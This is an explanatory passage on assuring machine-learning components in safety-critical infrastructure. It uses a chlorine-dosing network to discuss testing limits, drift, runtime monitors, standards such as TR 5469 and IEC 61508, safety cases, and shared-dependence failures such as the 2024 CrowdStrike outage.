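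Engineers also can't fix one problem in the network without risking changes to its other behaviour. If the works adds more storm records to the training data, the network may also behave differently in dry weather, so engineers need to repeat every earlier test. In conventional software, they usually design each safety measure not to interfere with the others, and test it separately.

Ordinary testing is much less effective on a network for a similar reason. The structure of a conventional program roughly follows the structure of the problem, so testers can cover both with a manageable number of cases. They can't rely on this with a network, because its structure has no such relation to the river.

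The training data can also be wrong. If the analyser read 20% low for one summer, the records overstate the river's chlorine demand for those months, and the network learns to overdose in warm water. A test on other records from the same summer would not reveal the mistake, because those records contain the same error.

### Errors that cluster in storms

A learned model tends to be worst where it has seen the fewest examples. Suppose storms make up 1% of all hours. The network's dose is dangerously wrong in 1 ordinary hour in 10,000 and in 1 storm hour in 50. The overall rate is

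$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0003$$

so the network is right 99.97% of the time, but two-thirds of its dangerous errors fall in storms. Those are also the hours when debris is most likely to foul the analyser and the operator is busiest. An assessor who multiplied the average error rate by the average failure rates of the other safeguards would therefore underestimate the risk.

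Three years of records contain about 260 storm hours, but these may come from only 25 storms. Hours within one storm resemble each other, so the network has effectively trained on closer to 25 examples than 260. TR 5469 suggests including rare, high-impact events in the input data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This would make errors during storms visible, but repeating the same 25 storms adds no information about the next storm.

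### When the river changes

A network can become less accurate after the works installs it, even if nobody changes it, because its inputs no longer resemble the training data. This is called data drift. After a wildfire upstream, for example, the river may carry more ash than at any time in the records. A new cloudiness meter that reads 10% higher than the old one has a similar effect, even though the river is the same.

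In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. Suppose a farm upstream starts to release ammonia, which reacts with chlorine but doesn't make the water cloudy. The inputs look normal, so the network still predicts a chlorine demand of 1 milligram per litre, but the true demand is 1.5. At a dose of 2, the residual falls to 0.5.

A check on the inputs would catch the ash but miss the ammonia. To catch the ammonia, the works has to compare the predicted demand with the actual demand, which it can calculate afterwards by subtracting the measured residual from the dose. If hourly prediction errors typically vary by 0.1 and are independent, the average over a day varies by only about 0.02, so a lasting shift of 0.1 would stand out within a day. Real errors persist from one hour to the next, so a reliable warning would take longer. The comparison also relies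 on the analyser. If the analyser starts to read low, the river's demand appears to have risen.

One response to drift is to let the network keep learning while it runs, but this creates a worse problem for the assessor because the running version is no longer the one that was tested. TR 5469's example classification allows learning during operation only where the component has no effect on a safety function. The works should therefore freeze the network, retrain it offline and assess each new version before installing it.

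### How long a test would have to be

An obvious alternative to checking the network's logic is to run it for a long time and count its dangerous failures. If failures arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, that chance must be no more than 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

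| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |

The first row meets only the lowest safety integrity level for a function in continuous use. A single failure during the test raises the required test time from about 3/λ to 4.7/λ, or 54 years for one unit.

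Running 100 identical units accumulates operating hours faster, but retraining undoes much of the benefit. If the supplier issues a new version every month, each version runs for about 730 hours at each works. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour before the next version arrives would take more than 400 works. The test conditions also have to resemble those in which the works will use the network. A hundred works in the same dry summer would experience hardly any storms. Even 34 years at one works include only about 3,000 storm hours, enough to rule out a rate of 1 dangerous failure in 1,000 storm hours.

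This arithmetic also applies to conventional software. Because no supplier tests a trip for 340 years, engineers also rely on the specification, design reviews and structured tests. A learned component lacks these kinds of evidence.

### What simulation adds and what it assumes

A simulator can supply the missing hours. If one computer simulates an hour of dosing in a second, 300,000 hours take about three and a half days. Testers can create storms on demand, break an analyser halfway through one, and try combinations that would be dangerous at a real treatment works. They also know the true chlorine demand at every moment, because they set it.

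All of this assumes that the simulated river behaves like the real one. If engineers build the simulator from the records that trained the network, both will have the same gaps. A simulator that calculates demand from temperature and cloudiness does not model ammonia, so the network could run for 300,000 simulated hours without a failure and still underdose the town's water in its first week of real operation. The result also depends on how often the testers make storms and faults occur in the simulation.

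TR 5469 recommends checking a simulator before using it to approve a system. The checks cover whether the simulator suits the purpose, whether its tests can reveal faults, whether its code is correct and how closely it reproduces real measurements. The works could keep the records of five storms out of both the training data and the simulator, then see whether the simulator reproduces them.

It could also run the network in shadow mode, where the old controller still sets the dose and the network's proposed doses are only recorded. This tests the network on the real river at no risk to the town. Shadow mode suits dosing fairly well because the river's chlorine demand doesn't depend much on the dose. It would be a weaker test of a network that switches power lines, since each switching action changes the conditions for the next.

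### Keeping the network out of the safety function

Neither inspection nor testing can establish that the network is safe enough, so the simplest remedy is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the network. TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the chlorine works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; can make its decisions | A learned trip |
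| A2 | Part of the safety system; can't make its decisions | Learned diagnosis of faults in the trip's analyser |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A learned tool that helps engineers choose the trip's threshold |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned dosing controller, with a conventional trip |
| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety function | A forecast of next month's chlorine purchases |

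The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods are known. A simple formula whose constants an engineer can check would be class I, while a deep network is more likely to be class II or III. Acceptability depends on both scales, so the same network could be acceptable for forecasting purchases and unacceptable as a trip.

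This is a strong reason to leave the trip at the works unchanged. The trip cuts the power when chlorine rises above a certain level, and using a neural network could only make that rule harder to verify.

The learned controller is at level C, so separating it from the trip isn't enough to show that the system is safe. Suppose that without the trip, the old controller would cause an overdose once in ten years and the network would cause one twice a year. With a trip that fails 1 time in 100, the town would get an overdose every 50 years instead of every 1,000. The trip would also be needed more than once a year, so the standard would grade it by its dangerous failures per hour.

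### A monitor around the network

The works can reduce how often it needs the trip by adding a runtime monitor, a small conventional program that checks the network's output before it reaches the pump. If a check fails, the monitor either limits the dose or hands control to the old PID controller. Engineers can specify every rule in the monitor and test it completely, so it can meet existing safety standards even though the network can't.

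The checks might look like this. The second analyser in the table is separate from the one that the network's controller uses.

| Check | Response if it fails | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Dose stays below 4 milligrams per litre and falls by no more than 0.02 a minute | Monitor holds the dose at the limit | A wrong dose within the limits |
| Residual on the second analyser is between 0.8 and 1.5 | PID controller takes over | A calibration mistake that affects both analysers |
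| River readings are within the range of the training records | PID controller takes over | Familiar readings in an unfamiliar combination |
| Average gap between predicted and actual demand over a day is below 0.1 | PID controller takes over and engineers investigate | A sudden change that does harm within hours |

The threshold of 0.8 has to allow for the ten-minute delay. Suppose the residual must never fall below 0.5. The network may lower the dose by up to 0.02 a minute, and the river's demand may rise by up to 0.01 a minute, so the residual at the pump could be 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 lower than at the analyser. The monitor therefore has to act at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the PID controller has to raise the dose immediately when it takes over. If the monitor acted only at a reading of 0.5, water with a residual of 0.2 could already be on its way to the tank.

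Tight limits can also remove the benefit of the network. If the monitor let the dose rise by only 0.02 a minute as well, adding 0.5 at the start of a storm would take 25 minutes, and the old controller might do better. TR 5469 warns that a component inside overly simple limits may just mimic them. The works might therefore let the dose rise quickly and accept relying more on the trip.

A wrong dose within the limits can still be unsafe. With a residual of 0.85 and 30 minutes in the tank, the water reaches a C.t of about 25. If the river is cold and disinfection needs a C.t of 30, the water is under-treated even though every check passes. Engineers can fix this by having the monitor calculate C.t from the residual, flow and temperature. But they can only write such a rule for a hazard they have identified, so the monitor won't cover hazards that the hazard analysis missed.

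Checking each river reading separately can also miss unusual combinations of readings. If each of the network's four inputs is divided into ten bands, there are 10,000 combinations. Three years of records cover about 26,000 hours, most of them in a few common combinations, so the network has probably never been trained on most of the others. Statistical methods can flag unusual combinations, but they make the monitor more complicated. The monitor could instead use the network's own estimate of its confidence, but TR 5469 cautions that learned classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence and no warning. A second network trained on the same records is less useful as a check than a conventional monitor.

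A monitor that checks once a minute makes about 526,000 checks a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause about five unnecessary switches a year. Operators who see too many false alarms may disable the monitor. Requiring three bad readings in a row would prevent most of them but delay a real switch by two minutes, so the threshold would have to be raised again.

The rule for switching back to the network needs as much thought. If the residual hovers around 0.8, an automatic rule could swap the two controllers every few minutes. The works could require six hours of normal readings and an operator's approval before switching back. The PID controller does the dosing in the meantime, so it has to be in working order. If it runs the plant for 200 hours in a month, that suggests the network isn't worth keeping.

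### Where the standards stand

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has been in its second edition since 2010. That edition advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, but gives little other help with assessing neural networks. The technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024, is guidance, so a company can't certify a product to it. It notes that some international standards forbid AI in safety functions.

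The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected to be published in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on the draft of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), closed in May 2025. The final texts of the hardware and software parts had entered the approval stage by 1 June 2026, with the next step scheduled for late August.

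The draft uses the three classes from TR 5469. According to the scope published in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the new edition will apply to class I software, and to class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope doesn't extend the standard's software rules to class III, but it allows a safety integrity level (SIL) for the hardware that runs class III software. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a neural network on "SIL 2 hardware" even if nobody has shown that the network itself is safe.

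TS 22440, which is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements, is further behind. Its first part, which contains the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024, and the German standards body DIN's entry for it, *Artificial intelligence*, lists it as starting in February 2025. Comments on a committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer companies with a class II component to unfinished rules.

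Car makers already have ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). In nuclear power, the Canadian, British and American regulators published joint principles in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. These relate the care needed to the consequences of a failure and to how autonomously the AI acts, but they add no binding requirements. The European rail software standard of 2011, EN 50128, advised against AI for fault correction at all four safety integrity levels. That advice does not cover other uses of AI, such as detecting obstacles on the track with a camera.

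### Safety cases

Without a standard to comply with, a company can try to argue directly that its system is safe by making a safety case. This is a structured argument with three parts: a claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, the evidence for that claim, and the reasoning that connects them.

The chlorine works might claim that overdosed water will reach the town less than once in 10,000 years. Its argument is that three things would all have to go wrong:

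- The network proposes a dangerous overdose, less than once a year. The evidence is three years in shadow mode without one.
- The monitor misses it, 1 time in 100. The evidence is the monitor's design records and tests.
- The trip fails, 1 time in 100. The evidence is the trip's test records.

The product is 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, which matches the claim, but a reviewer can now see two problems. First, a monitor that misses only 1 overdose in 100 has to be built and managed as a safety system, because ordinary controls get credit for no better than 1 in 10. Second, if the monitor and the trip both use the second analyser, the works can't multiply their failure rates, so it needs a third analyser or a weaker claim.

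In this case, the works also shouldn't claim much reliability for the network itself, because supporting a failure rate of once in ten years would take 30 years in shadow mode. It is far easier to claim little for the network and put the effort into the monitor and the trip.

### Building the argument for a learned component

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published the AMLAS guidance (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 to help companies build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages produces a piece of the argument and the evidence for it.

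1. **Scope.** Engineers state what the wider system needs from the component and where it will operate. For the works, this includes the range of river temperatures and flows.
2. **Requirements.** They turn those needs into something measurable, such as predicting chlorine demand to within 0.3 in storms, even if the cloudiness meter is 10% out.
3. **Data.** They show that the records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Here somebody should notice that there are only 25 storms.
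4. **Learning.** They record how they chose and trained the model, including the versions they rejected.
5. **Verification.** They test the model against the requirements with data that its developers haven't used.
6. **Deployment.** They install it in the real system and check that it still meets the requirements there, with the actual pump, monitor and fallback.

Engineers go back to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. If the learned controller fails verification for storm conditions, for instance, they may need to collect more data or narrow its scope so that the PID controller takes over in heavy rain.

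The second stage does the most to replace the missing specification. Engineers can write down how accurate a demand estimate must be and under what conditions, even though nobody can write down how to derive it from four river readings. AMLAS takes its initial safety requirements from an earlier hazard analysis, and it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. A works could complete all six stages with data from 25 storms, and someone would still have to judge whether that was acceptable.

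### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation

Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, has argued since 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence of its safety and tend to explain away any evidence against it. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

Her best example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had missed the danger. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, after 30 years of flying, had undermined the work.

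Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main hazards, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Other defenders of safety cases have added a search for counter-evidence. They list defeaters for each claim, meaning reasons it might be false, and the case isn't finished until someone has answered each one or accepted the remaining doubt. For the works, one defeater would be "the analyser read low during part of the training period". To answer it, an engineer would have to compare the old readings with the hand tests, and might discover the bad summer.

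This reply answers much of the objection, provided that the people who look for defeaters don't depend on the project's success. A team under pressure to finish can list easy defeaters as readily as it can collect favourable evidence. The bias also occurs outside safety cases. Boeing's assessment of MCAS, for example, rested on convenient assumptions about pilots. But the bias is more dangerous with a learned component, because favourable evidence is very easy to produce for a model that is right 99.97% of the time, while the evidence that matters comes from a few storms.

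### Proposals for where to draw the line

Some groups have proposed simpler rules for what AI may control. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) supports one of these. The briefing came from a working group of suppliers in the International Society of Automation's Global Cybersecurity Alliance, and Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC, led the research. It isn't an official position of the society, and most participants came from companies that sell control systems.

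It draws a "bright line" between generative AI, such as language models, and other machine learning. In systems whose failure could have extreme consequences, generative AI may only advise a person who makes the decision. Other machine learning may act autonomously in these systems, even in advanced safety instrumented systems. The reason given is that generative AI isn't deterministic, while other machine learning can be deterministic and therefore testable.

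The restriction on language models is sensible, but their lack of determinism is a poor reason for it. Deterministic software gives the same output for the same input. The dosing network is deterministic and can still be wrong in every storm. As TR 5469 points out, a model can be deterministic and still behave unpredictably in an environment too complex to test fully. A supplier could make a language model more repeatable by removing the randomness from its choice of words, but that would not make it safer. The briefing also describes machine learning that adjusts itself over repeated use, which means the system changes after testing.

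*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* offers a better criterion in its history of nuclear plants. When small digital controllers replaced circuit boards, their software ran to well over 20,000 lines, which some engineers consider the most that formal verification can handle. For certain very high-impact systems, engineers put the complex device inside a simple logic device that they could test completely. The monitor around the dosing network uses the same approach, which works for any kind of model.

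One of the briefing's fictional examples also doesn't fit its bright line well. In it, a conventional machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power a car-charging station can draw. An operator accepts the forecast, and the power line feeding the station overloads and disconnects. The model wasn't generative, and a person made the decision. A software check against live grid data would have helped, as the briefing suggests.

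Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory match the strictness of controls to the severity of the possible harm. They also distinguish utilities that build their own models from those that buy a tool or a device with a model inside. They note that small utilities often can't get a supplier to change its product, and that some suppliers won't last as long as the equipment. A small water company in that position could at least make the purchase conditional on a description of the training data, notice of every new version and a way to switch the model off.

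Idaho National Laboratory also takes a consequence-driven approach in its readiness framework for utilities. The laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) cites data from across industries in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. The figure isn't specific to utilities or automated control, but it is a reason to measure the benefit of a learned component before spending money on making it safe.

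| Approach | What decides | Learned dosing controller | Learned trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA alliance working group | Type of AI and criticality of the system | Allowed to act alone | Allowed if deterministic and tested |
| Stewart and colleagues | Consequence of a wrong action | Controls in proportion to the harm | May need a conventional fallback |
| TR 5469 | Class of technology and closeness to the safety function | Additional requirements for class II; no known adequate method for class III | The same, with the AI now making the safety decision |

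A rule based on consequences is more useful to the works than one based on types of AI, because it directs attention to what happens when the dose is wrong. It still needs the distinction in TR 5469 between running the process and protecting people from it. A learned controller could save chlorine and react sooner to storms, and a monitor and a trip can limit the damage it does. A learned trip would replace a one-line rule that already works, and there would be no further safeguard if it failed.

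## When many operators depend on the same system

Shared dependence means that many organisations rely on the same supplier, model, cloud service or data feed, so they can all fail together even though each looks safe on its own. This is common-cause failure across a whole sector. Just as one hidden cause can disable two safety trips at a single plant, it can disable the controls of a hundred plants at once.

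Suppose 100 waterworks each lose their control software on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one waterworks fails about every ten days, and three or more fail on the same day only about once in 18 years. If all 100 lose control only when a shared cloud service fails, they all fail together about once every three years. Each waterworks has the same risk in both cases, and the average loss across all 100 is still 36.5 days a year. But a region with enough crews and water tankers to help two waterworks at once can almost always cope with independent failures, and cannot cope with a shared one.

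In a cascading failure, one organisation's failure causes another to fail. For example, a blackout stops a water company's pumps, and then a hospital loses its water. A full reservoir or a backup generator can stop a cascade, but neither helps with a fault that is already in every plant's software.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-measured case of shared dependence involved ordinary software, not AI. CrowdStrike sells a security program that detects attacks on organisations' computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a small file of new detection rules that crashed the Windows computers that received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

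CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition behind the new rules, which had 21 input fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for about five months, because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field and the program never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. The checking software missed the problem because it was written as if the program would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike's product includes machine-learning models, but the company says the faulty file was separate from them.

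Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights that day, 4.6% of those scheduled worldwide. Several large US carriers stopped take-offs, but aircraft already in the air continued to their destinations. Airport staff in several countries checked passengers in by hand. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the outage also interrupted critical hospital care.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but recovery took days. Many computers couldn't restart properly to download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. At 15 minutes each, ten technicians would need 25 hours to repair 1,000 computers. Some organisations had also stored the keys to their encrypted disks on servers that had crashed.

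According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines running its software were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. These figures include any machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline may have been higher than the overall shortfall.

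Delta Air Lines' crew-tracking program was running again on the first day but couldn't work through the backlog of changes. Crews were in the wrong cities, and those who reached their aircraft often hit their legal limit on flying time before the airline could find the rest of the crew. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, while American and United recovered much faster from the same fault.

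CrowdStrike's main remedy is staged deployment. A new file now goes to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups after a waiting period. If the first group had been 1% of the machines affected, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged deployment works well for a fault that shows up within minutes.

Trying a new version at one waterworks first would work less well for a learned component such as the dosing network, whose errors cluster in storms. A trial during a dry week might reveal no problems. Once all the works on a river had installed that version, they could all underdose in the same storm without any computer crashing.

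### Controllers that work against each other

Plants can also get into trouble together without sharing a supplier, if their controllers act on the same thing. Suppose several works feed one town, and each responds to a shortage by adding a fraction $g$ of the missing flow. If $n$ works respond at the same moment, a shortage of $e$ becomes

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - ng)\,e$$

A single works that adds all the missing flow ($g = 1$) fixes the shortage in one step. With two such works, a town that is 10 litres per second short gets 20 more, 10 above what it needs. Each works then cuts its flow by 10, and the shortage returns. With three, each swing is twice as large as the last. If each works added only half the missing flow, three could supply the town safely, but a fourth would start the swings again. Every controller does what its designers intended, so testers who examined one at a time would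 find nothing wrong.

### RAND's simulated grid

In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues adapted an existing model of an electricity grid with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much to consume. Each operator tries to increase its own payoff, but all of them lose heavily if supply and demand don't match. The combined payoff measures how well the grid is doing. Its best value in these simulations was about zero, and lower values were worse.

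At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to revise its plan, unless a network fault has cut that operator off. The operator chooses option $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{T u(b)}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the option's payoff given everyone else's current plans, the sum covers all the options the operator can consider, and $T$ sets how reliably it picks the best one. With two options worth 2 and 0, an operator with $T = 1$ picks the worse one about 12% of the time. With $T = 3$, it does so about once in 400 choices.

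The researchers gave some operators one AI capability at a time and varied how many had it.

| What AI adds | Result as more operators use it |
|---|---|
| A choice among all possible plans, when other operators can only consider plans close to their current one | More runs slip into a much worse state |
| More frequent decisions | Runs settle at a stable level |
| Fewer lost connections | Runs settle at a stable level |
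| More reliable choice of the best option | Runs settle at a stable level |

The researchers simulated each combination of four capabilities and seven levels of adoption 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run. That makes 1,400 runs, which RAND rounds up to "thousands" in its article for general readers.

The grid did better when a few operators had the wider choice. The combined payoff ended at around −15,000, compared with about −970,000 when every operator had to stay close to its current plan. As more operators got the wider choice, more runs fell to about −4.5 million and stayed there. The paper describes one of its main charts as showing both three and six adopters of each kind, so it can't support an exact threshold.

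Operators who can choose any plan occasionally pick a very bad one, and the next operator often can't make up for it. Those limited to small changes can only make small mistakes, so they steady the grid. (RAND's article says that operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' moves, but nothing in the model represents understanding.)

The result is weaker evidence about AI than the headline finding suggests. In the original model, every operator could already choose any plan, and when Tapia and colleagues reran it without AI, many runs slipped in the same way. Large moves combined with occasional bad choices cause the slip, whoever makes them. The researchers tested each capability separately, so operators with more options were no better at choosing among them. A real AI system might give operators more options and also help them choose better, which might make the slip rarer.

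Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the published results of the model they started from. Their version has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a slip means a fall in the combined payoff, not a blackout. RAND released the study as a working paper to invite comments, without formal peer review.

A simulation like this can show that, under stated rules, a capability that helps one operator may harm the whole system. Changing one rule at a time helps to identify the cause. The simulation can't show how likely the harm is on a real grid, where operators don't choose by this formula. To estimate that likelihood, researchers would have to fit the model to records of real decisions and check whether it predicts other decisions they had left out.

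Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or keeping AI to positions where a bad decision does little damage. They also suggest limiting the range of actions AI can take, as the monitor around the dosing network does. In their model, though, very tight limits on everyone greatly reduce performance.

Automation across many sites can also strengthen a grid. RAND's article describes a separate model of one very cold week in Europe, in which software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. But if one supplier ran that software in every building, a single bad update could remove the extra reserve on the coldest day of the year.

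### What a plant-by-plant assessment misses

An assessor at the chlorine works could enter "cloud service fails" in a fault tree with the correct probability and still miss the danger to the sector, because that probability is the same whether the works is the service's only customer or one of 100.

The assessor may also count on outside help that won't be available. Suppose a contractor has four crews, each repair takes three hours, and 12 waterworks call at once. The last four wait six hours for a crew and nine hours until they are working again. If their reservoirs hold six hours' supply, the towns they serve run out of water, even though each waterworks' emergency plan was realistic for a failure that affected it alone.

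Another reason interactions between controllers are hard to see is that they depend on settings at other companies, which the assessor has no right to inspect or change. An STPA control structure can include several companies, but someone, probably a regulator, has to be able to collect the information from them.

### Maps, stress tests and incident reports

A dependency map records which suppliers, model versions, cloud services and data feeds each plant uses, and what those suppliers rely on. These indirect dependencies matter most. If 12 plants buy their controls from three suppliers, with four plants per supplier, the largest shared failure seems to affect four plants. But if two of the suppliers rent space in the same data centre, an outage there could affect eight.

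Many operators can't yet draw the first layer of such a map. In Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, Martin Riley of Bridewell says the largest challenge with industrial control systems is knowing what equipment is there, and that most organisations can't afford the tools to find out. Bridewell sells security services to these organisations, so he has an interest in saying this. The task is also growing. In Infosecurity Magazine's *The Evolving Cybersecurity Challenge for Critical Infrastructure*, Scott McKinnon of Palo Alto Networks, another security supplier, expects modern operational technology to be managed partly from the cloud. ARI (2026), a report from a US policy group, starts instead with AI infrastructure, treating it as a critical sector and mapping its links to the others.

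In a sector-wide stress test, many organisations lose the same service at once. The company with 12 works would have to find the 50 or so people it needs for manual operation while its neighbours were looking for the same people. Governments have started by testing their own role in such a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated crisis involving AI. These sessions test decisions at the top but can't show whether a waterworks' old controller still runs.

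Incident reports can reveal a shared fault before it causes many operators to fail at once. Suppose a new model version underdoses at three of 40 treatment works during a storm. Staff at each works see only one unusual night, but a regulator who receives all three reports can see that the works were running the same version, provided the reports name it. RAND's article recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI, which would also help regulators identify which companies depend on the same system.

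### The UK's monitoring framework

RAND Europe and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are developing a framework for monitoring these risks across sectors. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes the research, which uses interviews, surveys and workshops and covers energy and water in more detail than food and telecommunications. The framework separates three things, which the examples on the right illustrate.

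| Dimension | Question | Possible indicator for waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How far does the organisation use AI? | Share of works where a learned component sets the dose |
| Sources of fragility | What could make that use dangerous? | Share of those works with the same supplier; hours since operators last dosed by hand |
| Maturity of safeguards | How well could it cope with a failure? | Date of the last successful switch to the fallback |

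Separating the three is sensible because exposure alone can mislead. A company that uses AI at 40 works and tests its fallback every month may be safer than one that uses AI at five and has never tested its fallback. The last column shows how easily the framework could go wrong, since a company can truthfully report a fallback plan that nobody has tried. The indicators should therefore record tests and their results instead of documents.

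As of early October 2026, the project's page listed no findings, and no results appear to be public elsewhere. The framework is therefore a plan for collecting evidence, and nobody can yet use it to assess how fragile British infrastructure is.

### The case for and against diverse suppliers

The obvious remedy for shared dependence is to use different suppliers. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, Humphreys and Tang's analysis for the US Congress, notes that disruption may spread more widely when a few providers supply the components of IT systems. The outage supports this. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they didn't use the faulty file.

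If the 100 waterworks were split equally among four independent cloud services, each as reliable as the first, a failure would stop 25 works instead of 100. But failures would occur about every 250 days instead of every 1,000, so the average loss would still be 36.5 days a year. Splitting the works is worth paying for if the harm grows faster than the number of works affected, for instance because the region can help 25 towns but not 100.

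Diversity has considerable drawbacks. If the four services each failed twice as often as the original one, perhaps because smaller companies ran them, the average loss would double. Each extra product also needs its own updates, spare parts and trained staff. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER magazine's *Minutes to Exploit*, expects more frequent software patches and a glut of unsupported products, and says almost no one can afford to upgrade everything at once. More products would add to that burden, though he isn't writing about diversity.

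Diversity also slows down the testing of learned components. If 100 works all used the same network, they could finish the 300,000-hour test in four months. Split among four networks, each network would need its own test, which would take its 25 works more than 16 months.

An individual operator has little reason to accept the costs of using a different system from its neighbours. It benefits only if they can help it when its own supplier fails, so each operator sensibly buys the best product and the sector ends up with a single supplier. A regulator who wants diversity would have to require it or pay for it.

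Some cheaper measures limit the same risk. Waterworks that share a supplier can install updates on different days, and each can keep a local controller that runs without the cloud. For the 100 waterworks, a conventional controller that staff test every month would probably be a better investment than adding three more suppliers. The case for supplier diversity is stronger where no local fallback could keep the service running and the region couldn't cope with losing every plant at once.
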